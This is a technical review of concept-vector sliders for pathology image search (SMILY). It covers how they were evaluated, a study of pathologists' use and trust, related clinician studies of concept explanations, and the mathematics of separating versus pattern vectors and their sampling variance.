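Cai and colleagues didn't ask the raters whether the results still resembled the query. With the slider pushed far enough, a search can return images that score well on concept presence whatever the query was. Ratings also varied less with the slider than with the plain search (a standard deviation of 0.7 against 1.0). This could be because different queries were converging on similar images, but a slider that worked reliably would produce the same pattern.

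Another open question is whether the slider works in reverse. The pathologists had described situations that called for less of a concept, but the paper reports only increases. This gap matters because the negative direction was the one that surprised users during development. Cai and colleagues responded with relative vectors, but no ratings show that these fixed the problem, and the paper doesn't specify which kind of vector the rating test used.

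The test also had no random direction as a control. One would have been useful because the pathologist chose queries for situations where a user would want to change the concept, and the plain results scored low on that concept. If a query has unusually few fused glands, a large step in almost any direction will tend to bring back more of them, because the results drift towards ordinary tissue. This drift probably accounts for little of the gain here, since ordinary tissue is not heavily overstained or full of fused glands and so should not average 5.4 out of 7. The control would matter much more for a slider with a weaker effect.

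A few months earlier, the same research group had used a control of this kind in blinded ratings of SMILY, the underlying search engine. Hegde and colleagues returned randomly chosen patches for a quarter of the queries. Raters also scored each result's overall resemblance to the query from 0 to 100. A result scored 50 if it matched the query on the presence of tumour but not on grade, 75 if the grade matched too, and 100 if it also shared a histologic feature. SMILY's results averaged 61.0 and the random patches 30.0. The same scale could have been used to measure how much resemblance is lost when a slider is applied.

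### What a complete test would measure

A complete test needs at least three measurements at each slider setting:

- **On-target change**: how much more (or less) of the named concept the results contain than at zero.
- **Off-target change**: how much the other concepts change.
- **Similarity kept**: how closely the results still resemble the original query.

The four-patch example from the previous section shows why one measurement isn't enough. The table compares patch A, the top result with the slider at zero, to the top result at each setting.

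| Search | Top result | Change in fusion | Change in stroma | Squared distance from the original query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider at zero | A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Clean vector, $a=1$ | B | +0.8 | +0.1 | 1.04 |
| Clean vector, $a=3$ | D | +2.3 | −0.1 | 6.25 |
| Entangled vector, $a=1$ | C | +0.7 | +0.9 | 1.81 |

A rater who scores only fusion would prefer D, the patch least like the query, and would see hardly any difference between B and C. Only the stroma column shows that C came from a bad vector, and only the distance column shows that D came from a slider set too far.

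The number of settings matters because the length of a concept vector is arbitrary, so nobody can tell in advance which setting is moderate. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adjusts concepts in ordinary photographs using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of many. When the "germany" feature was raised in a picture of an Irish police vehicle, the original picture remained the closest match, but the second match changed from an Irish police vehicle to a German one. A good slider should work this way, changing the country while keeping the police vehicle. Larger adjustments moved the embedding further from the original. Testing several settings would show where the useful range ends, which is more practical than a single average.

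Off-target change would be easy to measure for the concepts that already have sliders. Raters could score all four concepts in each slider's results, which would give a four-by-four grid. Cai and colleagues report only the diagonal, where each slider's results are scored on its own concept. Features without a slider, such as the scanner or the laboratory, could be checked without raters if the archive records them.

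Similarity is harder to rate because experts disagree about it. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists scored the top five matches for 50 chest CT scans. One gave 53% of the matches a score of 4 or 5, and the other gave 76%. Their agreement was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The same raters should therefore judge the results with and without the slider, so that a strict rater affects both equally. The average score also fell from 4.25 for the first match to 3.81 for the third, even without a slider, so a fair comparison has to compare results at the same rank.

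Two further checks can be run by computer alone. The first measures how much the results for different queries overlap at the same slider setting. *Concept Retrieval* (2025), a paper on finding images that share a concept with a query, requires the images for a concept to vary rather than look nearly identical. A slider should also meet the stricter condition that two unlike cases don't return the same page of results.

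The second check is whether the shifted query stays close to the embeddings of real tissue images. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on collages of everyday pictures. They removed a concept either by covering part of the image or by subtracting the concept from the embedding, then measured how far the result was from the embeddings of normal images. Subtraction stayed closer than covering in all six networks they tried. With DINOv2, for example, subtraction scored 0.65 and the best way of covering the image scored 1.06 (lower is better). This is only partly encouraging for sliders, because the study removed something the picture contained, whereas a pathologist often uses a slider to add something the query lacks.

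None of this would take an unusual amount of expert time. Two pathologists could rate the results of the same 40 queries at five slider settings, two of them negative. If each pathologist gave every set of results five scores (one for each of the four concepts and one for overall similarity), they would produce 2,000 scores in total. To evaluate the search engine, Hegde and colleagues had pathologists assess nearly 1,300 individual search results, some of them on two scales.

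### Expert ratings since 2019

No later published study appears to have replicated the slider ratings or had experts rate medical search results with and without a concept control. Related studies each cover part of the problem. In the reader study by Wang and colleagues, the four pathologists made diagnoses and judged the relevance of the top five slides, but they were evaluating retrieval as a whole, not a control for steering it.

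*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) comes closer in its search method. A language model turns a written clinical request into concept features, and the engine looks for images with those features. Another language model checked the concept names by ranking the true description of each concept against four alternatives. This automated check doesn't show whether a clinician would find the requested concept in the results.

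*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes PICASSO, the nearest equivalent in pathology, which is built on a current foundation model. PICASSO uses a sparse autoencoder to find thousands of concepts in tissue patches from 32 types of cancer. The user can raise or lower a concept in a patch's embedding, and an image generator draws the tissue that the altered embedding represents. Two pathologists named the concepts, partly by looking at series of these generated images in which one concept grew stronger.

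A generated series has an advantage over search results, which come from different patients and so differ in many ways at once. In the series, only one concept score changes, and any other change in the picture is visible. For one concept, for example, lymphocytes and cancer cells increased together. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also tested lowering concept scores. Switching off the two main concepts for folded tissue removed the folds from more than 80% of 100 images, judged by manual inspection. But the generator may fill in plausible tissue that no patient had, whereas a search engine can only return images in its gallery. The pathologists also described the images without a blinded comparison against an unaltered set.

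## Pathologists using the sliders on difficult prostate cases

The blinded ratings showed that a slider brings up more of its concept, but the raters weren't making diagnoses. In a second study, Cai and colleagues gave 12 pathologists difficult prostate images to grade, half of them with SMILY's refinement tools and half with a plain search engine. The pathologists strongly preferred the tools. The study was too small to tell whether the tools made their diagnoses better or worse.

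### The study and its results

The pathologists had between 1 and 20 years of experience after residency (9.8 on average). After an online tutorial, each spent an hour and a half on six images, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. Cai and colleagues picked images that had received conflicting diagnoses. Two lay on the border between cancer grades, two contained an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two mixed several clinical patterns. Each pathologist analysed one image of each kind with SMILY and one with the plain interface, which showed the most similar images in a ranked grid. The researchers called the interfaces "Version A" and "Version B" to avoid hinting at which one they had designed.

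All the ratings below are averages on a 7-point scale.

| Rating | Plain list | SMILY | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.034 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Trust: capability | 4.7 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| Trust: benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 | <0.001 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.67 | 5.58 | 0.001 |

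Capability is how well the system seems to do its job, and benevolence is how much it seems to serve the user's interests. The pathologists rated usefulness and effort after each image, and the other items once at the end. All 12 preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". With the plain list, they went through an average of 2.6 pages of results, but with SMILY they usually stayed on the first page and refined the search.

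There was no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or in the pathologists' confidence in their decisions (p = 0.7). Cai and colleagues describe this as a gain in usefulness and trust "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which is more than the data can support. Twelve pathologists with three images per interface made only 36 diagnoses on each side. Suppose accuracy was about 70% with both interfaces. If each diagnosis counts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

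$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.7\times0.3}{36}}\approx0.11,$$

so the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points in either direction. A tool that raised or lowered accuracy by ten points would probably have gone undetected. The paper doesn't report the accuracy figures themselves, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

The ratings also can't show how much the sliders contributed, because SMILY had other tools that the plain interface lacked: cropping, refinement by example, a filter for choosing which diagnoses to compare, a way to see different variants within a diagnosis, and a scatterplot of the results. The pathologists might have liked SMILY just as much without the sliders. Testing this would require a third interface with every tool except the sliders.

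### How the pathologists used the sliders

According to the activity logs and the pathologists' comments, the sliders' most distinctive use was on borderline cases. Some pathologists moved the fused-glands slider through its range and looked at the diagnoses of the retrieved images to judge where their own case belonged between grades 3 and 4. A ranked list doesn't allow this comparison, because it shows only the images closest to a single query.

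One pathologist noticed that refining by example wasn't improving his search results, because the examples he picked, like his original image, contained a lot of stroma. The results improved when he switched to the concept sliders.

The list of sliders also served as a checklist. One pathologist said that glancing at it could remind them of a feature they hadn't considered, such as flattening of the lumen (the space inside a gland). Others said that the sliders made them think about which components gave an image its appearance, whereas picking examples was more intuitive. One user said the tools made them think "maybe too much".

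Pathologists also used the refinement tools to investigate odd results. When SMILY kept returning images of a precancerous condition called PIN, one pathologist began to wonder whether they had missed it in their own case. Such results can point to a real finding or waste the pathologist's time. To investigate them, pathologists removed the feature they suspected of causing the odd results and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, that feature was probably responsible, but the pathologist still had to decide whether it mattered. Most of the paper's examples involve cropping out part of the image, so they are weaker evidence that sliders are good for this purpose.

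Each step with a slider was much faster than a step with examples:

| Tool | Median time per step | Median time per run of consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Concept sliders | 15 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Examples | 86 seconds | 139 seconds |

With examples, the user has to look through the results, choose some (two on average), and judge whether the new results are better. Cai and colleagues think choosing examples and judging subtle changes account for most of the extra time. The gap is much smaller for whole runs than for single steps, presumably because users made more slider adjustments in a row. The pathologists also chose which tool to use and when, so they may have used the two tools for different problems. We can conclude from the times that sliders are quick to try, but not that they help users find the right image sooner.

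### When a slider goes too far

With the fused-glands slider at its maximum, some searches returned benign stroma, a harmless connective tissue that has no fused glands but whose small dots look like extremely fused ones. Cai and colleagues describe such failures as rare, but this one was jarring because fused glands and benign stroma have opposite implications. An extra feature biologically related to fused glands would have been easier to understand.

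At such a high setting, an image can reach the top of the results on its concept score alone. If the classifier that produced the vector saw few examples of dotted stroma without fused glands, its training would not have prevented it from giving such stroma a high score. Cai and colleagues suggest including look-alikes of this kind in the negative set. That should help with look-alikes somebody has already noticed, but not if the embedding places the two kinds of tissue in nearly the same spot, because then no direction can separate them.

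The blinded ratings didn't show this problem, even though raters scored the fused-glands slider. The researchers may not have moved the slider as far, and a few bad images could go unnoticed in an average over ten queries anyway. Pathologists who move a slider will sometimes push it to the end, so the extreme settings need testing too.

Pathologists can easily recognise benign stroma as a mistake, but one user had a subtler worry. At the maximum setting, this user saw images that were "beyond fused". The search had been returning grade 4 patterns, and the user wanted to keep those while adjusting their appearance. The user was afraid of "injecting too much of my interpretation" and then getting it back from the search engine.

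### How a slider can confirm a wrong guess

That fear is justified, as much because of how the search works as because of psychology. Some pathologists treated the diagnoses in the results as evidence, and felt reassured when each round of refinement returned more similar images with the diagnosis they suspected. But fused glands are one of the features that define grade 4, so a search for more fusion will return more grade 4 images whatever the patient has.

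Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, with the slider at zero, most of the results are grade 4 for 80% of true grade 4 cases and for 30% of true grade 3 cases. Seeing a page of mostly grade 4 images then multiplies the odds of grade 4 by

$$\frac{0.80}{0.30}\approx2.7 .$$

Now suppose the user pushes the fusion slider so far that grade 4 images make up most of the results for 98% of grade 4 cases and 95% of grade 3 cases. Seeing mostly grade 4 results now multiplies the odds that the case is grade 4 by only $0.98/0.95\approx1.03$, so it is almost worthless as evidence. But the page looks more convincing than before because it contains more grade 4 images.

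Refining by example carries the same risk, since a pathologist who picks results that look like grade 4 will get more of them. Cropping can carry it too, if the user crops to the one gland that supports their guess. In each case the tool does what the user asked, so it is a mistake to read the result as an independent opinion.

Pathologists can still learn things from the images that they can't learn from the mix of diagnoses on the page, by comparing their case by eye with both fused and separate glands. SMILY's diagnosis filter helps because it can show the closest grade 3 and grade 4 images side by side, which the pathologists had asked for during development.

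Cai and colleagues raise the risk of confirmation bias but say they found no evidence of worse decisions with SMILY. This is little reassurance, because their study could easily have missed a ten-point drop in accuracy. They also propose two remedies, though they don't test either. The interface could highlight refinements the user hasn't tried, or it could alert the user when a refinement has increased the evidence for a diagnosis they weren't considering. Highlighting untried refinements would encourage a pathologist who has only asked for more fusion to ask for less as well. The alert would have to allow for the slider's own effect, since turning fusion down will bring up more grade 3 images even for a clear grade 4 case.

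The trust ratings have a related weakness. Trust is useful to a doctor when it rises for good results and falls for bad ones. The questionnaire asked about trust once, after all six images, so it can't show whether the pathologists trusted SMILY more when it was right. Ratings of benevolence rose the most, which Cai and colleagues suggest may be because the tools adapted to the user's interests. But the tools might also seem benevolent when they adapt to a user's mistaken idea.

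### Satisfaction from controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied controls for social media feeds, including some that had random effects. Users were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. Cai and colleagues cite this work as a reason to worry that users may believe their results are improving when they aren't.

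The placebo effect may be much smaller than it first seemed. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested it again with 762 people from a representative panel of US households. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with no control, a working popularity slider, a fake slider that shuffled the feed, or a button that swapped the first two threads. In the original experiment, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, but in the new one the largest difference between any two conditions was about 0.13 points. Only 28% of people given the fake slider used it, which partly explains the small average. Those who used it felt slightly more in control, and more satisfied as a result. Hsu and colleagues' explanation is that people who expect a control to help are more likely to use it, and then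 to notice evidence that it did.

SMILY's sliders are not placebos, since raters who didn't know which results came from a slider still found more of the concept in them. Pathologists can also check the images themselves, whereas it is hard to judge whether a feed has become more "popular". But people can still rate a working control higher partly because they enjoy having one. SMILY's gain in usefulness was 1.0 point, about the same as the original placebo effect and far larger than the one in the new experiment. Its gain in benevolence was 3.2 points, larger than either effect. Neither feed experiment involved experts or a serious decision, so we can't tell from them how much of SMILY's gain is placebo. A study could measure this by giving some pathologists sliders that move the query in random directions.

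### Later studies with clinicians

No later study appears to have given clinicians a concept slider for image search and measured their diagnoses. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, praise SMILY's tools for helping with the task and making the algorithm more transparent, but they find comparatively few prospective studies of clinical AI in real working conditions. The study with 12 pathologists was not one of these, because it used selected images and no patients were waiting for a diagnosis.

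Newer evidence comes from search without sliders. In the reader study by Wang and colleagues, the effect of retrieved cases on diagnosis varied by task and reader, but confidence rose for every reader on every task. Roesel and colleagues cite an oral pathology study in which image retrieval raised diagnostic accuracy, most for under-represented tumours. They have not yet tested whether their own search engine helps pathologists.

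Most research with concepts comes from dermatology and involves a classifier that proposes a diagnosis and lists the features behind it. Clinicians who rely too heavily on such a classifier may accept its wrong answers. SMILY proposes no diagnosis, so the main danger is that users rely too heavily on their own first guess.

#### Showing clinicians the concepts

The largest of these studies is by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first unaided, then with a classifier's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation named features such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion" and marked where they were.

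| Support | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the classifier | Agreement when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and concepts | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

The classifier's diagnosis made a clear difference to balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles), but adding the concepts did not (p = 0.34). The concepts increased the clinicians' trust in the classifier's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%. This resembles the SMILY result, but with nearly ten times as many participants.

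The last column is the most worrying. Clinicians' agreement with the classifier's mistakes rose by almost 5 points, although an explanation should help them notice those mistakes. The increase wasn't statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points), so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the concepts helped clinicians catch errors.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports a more favourable result. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each while their eye movements were tracked. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the classifier's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with concepts added (p = 0.013). That gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 didn't change.

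Chanda and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference from the 2024 result. The newer classifier was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, and the screen showed only the explanation with the highest classifier confidence. In 2024 the screen had shown every feature the classifier detected, including doubtful ones. If the change in display explains the difference, a few reliable concepts may be more useful than a long list. However, every dermatologist saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then with concepts. Some of the gain could come from seeing the same images again, although Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly.

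Clinicians outside dermatology have also become more confident without becoming correspondingly more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics used an interactive system that showed which patient data drove its predictions. Their confidence rose significantly, but their accuracy did not. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, when a breast cancer system displayed high confidence in its answers, 28 health professionals trusted it more, relied on it too heavily and became less accurate. Neither system used concept vectors, but both results are reasons not to treat increased trust as a benefit in itself.

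#### Letting clinicians correct the concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The clinicians had help from a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named features and then bases its diagnosis on them. Each of its 22 features had a slider, and moving one immediately updated the model's diagnosis. These sliders let clinicians correct the model's description of an image, whereas SMILY's sliders change what a search looks for.

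Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 adjustments, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments generally made the list of features more accurate but not the diagnosis, which suggests that the model weighed the features differently from the clinicians. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but the group was too small for this difference to be meaningful.

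The evidence on reliance is harder to interpret. The model was right on 70% of the images. Clinicians agreed with its diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they left the sliders alone, and with its initial diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they moved a slider. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped clinicians calibrate their trust, and that those who didn't use them trusted the model too much. But clinicians may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. The model may also have been right more than 70% of the time on the images where clinicians left the sliders alone.

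In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out that the study also lacked a comparison group, because all 12 clinicians had the model, its concepts and the sliders. They ran the missing comparisons themselves, but with 705 members of the public instead of clinicians. In one experiment people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other they told apart two species of sparrow. Separate groups worked unaided, with the model's answer, with its answer and concepts, or with concepts they could also correct.

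| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The three supported groups did not differ significantly in either experiment. More than a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Those who did so at least once were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than people given only the answer. Some of this difference may be because more motivated people used the controls, although the same comparison showed no benefit for the emails.

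Bogani and colleagues suspect that the concepts themselves explain the difference. It is easy to check whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but people disagree about whether an email conveys "time pressure". The researchers therefore expect correctable concepts to help most when the task is difficult and the concepts are easy to identify. Grading prostate cancer is certainly difficult, but clinical concepts may not be easy to identify, even for experts. In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians had selected for the same skin lesion and found an average overlap of only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pathologists could disagree about gland fusion in a similar way, so two who move the same slider may not be asking for the same thing.

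## What mathematical analysis shows about concept vectors

Even if all pathologists agreed on the labels, a fused-glands slider would still depend on how its developers compute the vector, which images they count as "without fused glands", and which layer of the network they use. Several papers show mathematically how these choices affect the vector. Most of them are about explaining classifiers, so applying their results to search takes some further reasoning.

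### Separating vectors and pattern vectors

SMILY's sliders come from a linear classifier, which learns to predict a label from an embedding. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that this approach is poorly suited to many purposes, because a classifier's weights show how to detect a concept in an embedding but not necessarily how the embedding changes when the concept appears.

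Let $x_i$ be the embedding of labelled image $i$, with $t_i=1$ if it shows the concept and $t_i=0$ if it doesn't. One standard linear method, ridge regression, finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (t_i-w\cdot x_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The last term, called regularisation, discourages large weights. The resulting $w$ is a separating vector. Pahde and colleagues propose predicting in the other direction, from the label to the embedding. Their pattern vector $v$ minimises

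$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-t_iv-c\rVert^2 ,$$

where $c$ is a vector too. With yes/no labels, this has a simple solution. The formula predicts the same embedding, $c$, for every image without the concept, and the same embedding, $c+v$, for every image with it. The single point with the smallest total squared distance to a group of points is their mean, so $c=\mu_-$ and $c+v=\mu_+$, where $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ are the two group means. Subtracting gives

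$$v=\mu_+-\mu_- .$$

The pattern vector is just the difference between the two means.

An example shows how far apart the two vectors can be. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and fused glands raise the first by 1 on average and leave the second alone. The pattern vector is then $(1,0)$. Within each group the coordinates also vary for other reasons, with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

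The 0.8 means that patches with a high second coordinate tend to have a high first coordinate too. Dark staining could cause this: the second coordinate measures how dark the stain is, and the first mixes fusion with stain. Without regularisation, the least-squares separating vector is proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

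which is about 39 degrees away from the pattern vector. The second coordinate contains no information about fusion by itself, yet the classifier gives it a large negative weight. By subtracting the stain reading, it removes most of the stain's contribution to the first coordinate.

This makes the separating vector a better detector. Fused patches score 1 higher on average than the others with either the pattern vector $(1,0)$ or the separating vector $(1,-0.8)$. But the standard deviation of the scores within a group is 1 for the pattern vector and 0.6 for the separating vector. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a linear classifier's accuracy when its scores follow a normal distribution in each group. For two groups of equal size, the formula gives 69% for the pattern vector and 80% for the separating vector.

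The separating vector can be badly misleading when used to explain a classifier. Suppose a diagnostic classifier ignores fusion and depends only on the stain coordinate, so its gradient is $(0,1)$. The pattern vector gives the correct sensitivity, $(0,1)\cdot(1,0)=0$, but the separating vector gives $-0.8$ for every image, as if fused glands counted against the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a classifier that ignored the concept. As they rotated the direction of the noise, the sensitivity stayed at zero with the pattern vector but varied with the angle when they used a support vector machine, a common linear classifier.

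Differences in scale between coordinates also distort separating vectors. If one coordinate becomes ten times larger, so do the concept's effect on it and the matching entry of the pattern vector. An unregularised logistic regression instead makes its weight for that coordinate ten times smaller, which keeps its predictions the same. If both vectors were $(1,1)$ before, the pattern vector becomes $(10,1)$ and the separating vector becomes $(0.1,1)$, nearly 80 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues point out that developers can reduce this problem by putting all coordinates on a common scale first, but often don't.

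Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that, for groups of equal size, the ridge regression vector approaches the pattern vector's direction as the regularisation strength $\lambda$ grows. In the stain example, adding $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ makes the separating vector proportional to $(1+\lambda,-0.8)$. Its angle to the pattern vector is 39 degrees at $\lambda=0$, 22 degrees at $\lambda=1$ and less than 5 degrees at $\lambda=9$. Two developers with identical labels could therefore build noticeably different sliders by choosing different regularisation settings.

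### Which vector a search slider needs

Pahde and colleagues recommend pattern vectors where the direction matters, as in TCAV, and say that separating vectors may be better for deciding whether an image shows a concept. A slider combines these two uses. It moves the query in the vector's direction, which gives each gallery image $g$ a ranking bonus proportional to its concept score, $V\cdot g$. A separating vector could therefore give larger bonuses to images that show the concept, even if it doesn't point in the concept's direction.

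The table gives squared distances from a moved query to three gallery patches from the stain example, with the nearest patch in bold. The query starts at $(0,0)$, with no fused glands and average staining. Each patch's first coordinate is its fusion (0 or 1) plus 0.8 times its stain reading. The pattern vector is $(1,0)$ and the separating vector is $(1,-0.8)$.

| Patch | Embedding | Pattern, $a=1$ | Separating, $a=1$ | Pattern, $a=6$ | Separating, $a=6$ |
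|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused, average stain | (1, 0) | **0** | 0.64 | 25.00 | 48.04 |
| Fused, slightly pale | (0.6, −0.5) | 0.41 | **0.25** | 29.41 | **47.65** |
| Not fused, very dark | (1.6, 2) | 4.36 | 8.20 | **23.36** | 65.60 |

At $a=1$ the pattern vector moves the query to where the same tissue would be if its glands were fused, which is exactly what the user wants, and the patch there ranks first. The separating vector also returns fused glands, but it ranks paler slides higher because it moves the query towards pale staining as well as fusion.

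At $a=6$, the pattern vector wrongly ranks the very dark patch first, even though that patch has no fused glands. Its stain gives it the highest first coordinate and therefore the largest bonus, so it ranks first once $a$ passes about 4.6. This never happens with the separating vector, because the stain cancels out of the concept score.

So a pattern vector looks better for moderate requests ("this case, but with fused glands"), and a separating vector looks safer when users push the slider to its limit. This reasoning comes from a toy example, though, and real embeddings are messier. Pahde and colleagues tested TCAV and the correction of faulty classifiers, not search, so their results can't show which vector is better for search. A separating vector can also fail at extreme settings. SMILY's sliders came from a classifier, and one of them still returned benign stroma at its maximum. Comparing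 the two vectors in search would be easy because the same labelled images yield both.

A classifier also needs more labels than a pattern vector. To cancel out stain, it has to learn how the coordinates vary together, and 128 coordinates form 8,128 pairs. A hundred labelled images can't determine all of these reliably, whereas the pattern vector needs only two averages. In simulations by Pahde and colleagues, separating vectors changed direction from one random sample to the next. The researchers warn that the problem is worst when data are scarce, as they usually are for a slider built from expert labels.

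### How the number of negative images affects the vector

Developers usually draw the negative set at random, so a second draw gives a slightly different vector. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove that this variation falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random negative images. They measure the variation as the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates.

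The proof takes one line for a pattern vector. Hold the concept images fixed, so that $\mu_+$ is a constant. The only random part of $\mu_+-\mu_-$ is then the average of $N$ independent embeddings, so the total variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{N},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_-)$ is the sum of the coordinates' variances among the negative images. Doubling $N$ halves the variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many images.

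The proof for logistic regression is much longer and needs more assumptions. The random images must surround the average concept image, with some lying beyond it in every direction. Wenkmann and Garreau also assume that the vector converges to a limit as $N$ grows, and prove how fast it converges.

They checked the result on image classifiers, a network that predicts income from census data, language models applied to film reviews, and models that combine images and text. For each value of $N$ between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors from different random negatives, and they repeated this ten times. The variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in every case, but some methods followed the rule much more closely than others. The table shows values calculated from the curves they fitted for one layer of an image classifier, using the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".

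| Method | Variance at $N=10$ | Variance at $N=300$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 86% |
| Hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 37% |

A perfect $1/N$ decline would be a 97% reduction. Hinge loss, the training objective of a support vector machine and the default in the original TCAV software, benefited much less from extra negative examples on these images. One possible reason is that the software's training procedure is random, and adding images doesn't remove that randomness.

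Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means, with as many negatives as possible, for tasks that require a stable direction, such as removing bias from a model or steering its features. A search slider also requires a stable direction. They cite an earlier measurement that the method is about 46 times faster than the alternative.

More negatives needn't mean more labelling. Suppose the developers use random gallery patches as the negative set without checking them, and a share $s$ of these patches do have fused glands. If those patches resemble the labelled ones, the average of the negative set is $s\mu_++(1-s)\mu_-$, and the pattern vector becomes

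$$\mu_+-\big(s\mu_++(1-s)\mu_-\big)=(1-s)(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

FastCAV, a recent method that subtracts the average of all the images, gives a vector that is shorter than the pattern vector but points the same way. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that it is exactly half as long when the two groups are the same size.

#### Why TCAV scores can stay unstable

A stable vector doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score. The score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity, so it can change a lot when sensitivities near zero change sign. Suppose that, for 100 zebra photographs, the true sensitivity to stripes is clearly positive for 70 and exactly zero for the other 30. Even a tiny error in the vector then decides the sign for those 30. If the error shifts all 30 in the same direction, the score can be 0.7 in one run and 1.0 in the next.

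In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off as $N$ grew. They therefore recommend splitting the negative images among several runs and averaging the results to get stable scores. When they split 2,000 random images this way, the variance of the average fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this advice in *α-TCAV* because splitting the images leaves fewer for each run, which makes each vector noisier. They propose changing the score instead. Rather than counting each image as a yes or no, they give it a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with its sensitivity. An image whose sensitivity is near zero counts as about one half, so a small error has little effect. Assuming normally distributed vectors, they show that one version of this score, computed from a single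 vector trained on all the images, matches the multi-run average with no more variance.

The dispute doesn't affect sliders, because both papers favour computing one vector from all available images when the goal is a stable direction. A search also has no threshold at zero. A small error in the vector can swap two nearly tied gallery images, which is much less serious than reversing a conclusion about what a classifier relies on.

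#### What more negatives cannot fix

The $1/N$ result holds the concept images fixed, and these are the ones that need expert labels. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues give the covariance of the pattern vector when both groups are random samples:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+}+\frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of images with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances within the two groups. More negatives shrink only the second term. If both groups vary equally and start out equal in size, even an unlimited supply of negatives only halves the total variance, which is what doubling both groups would achieve.

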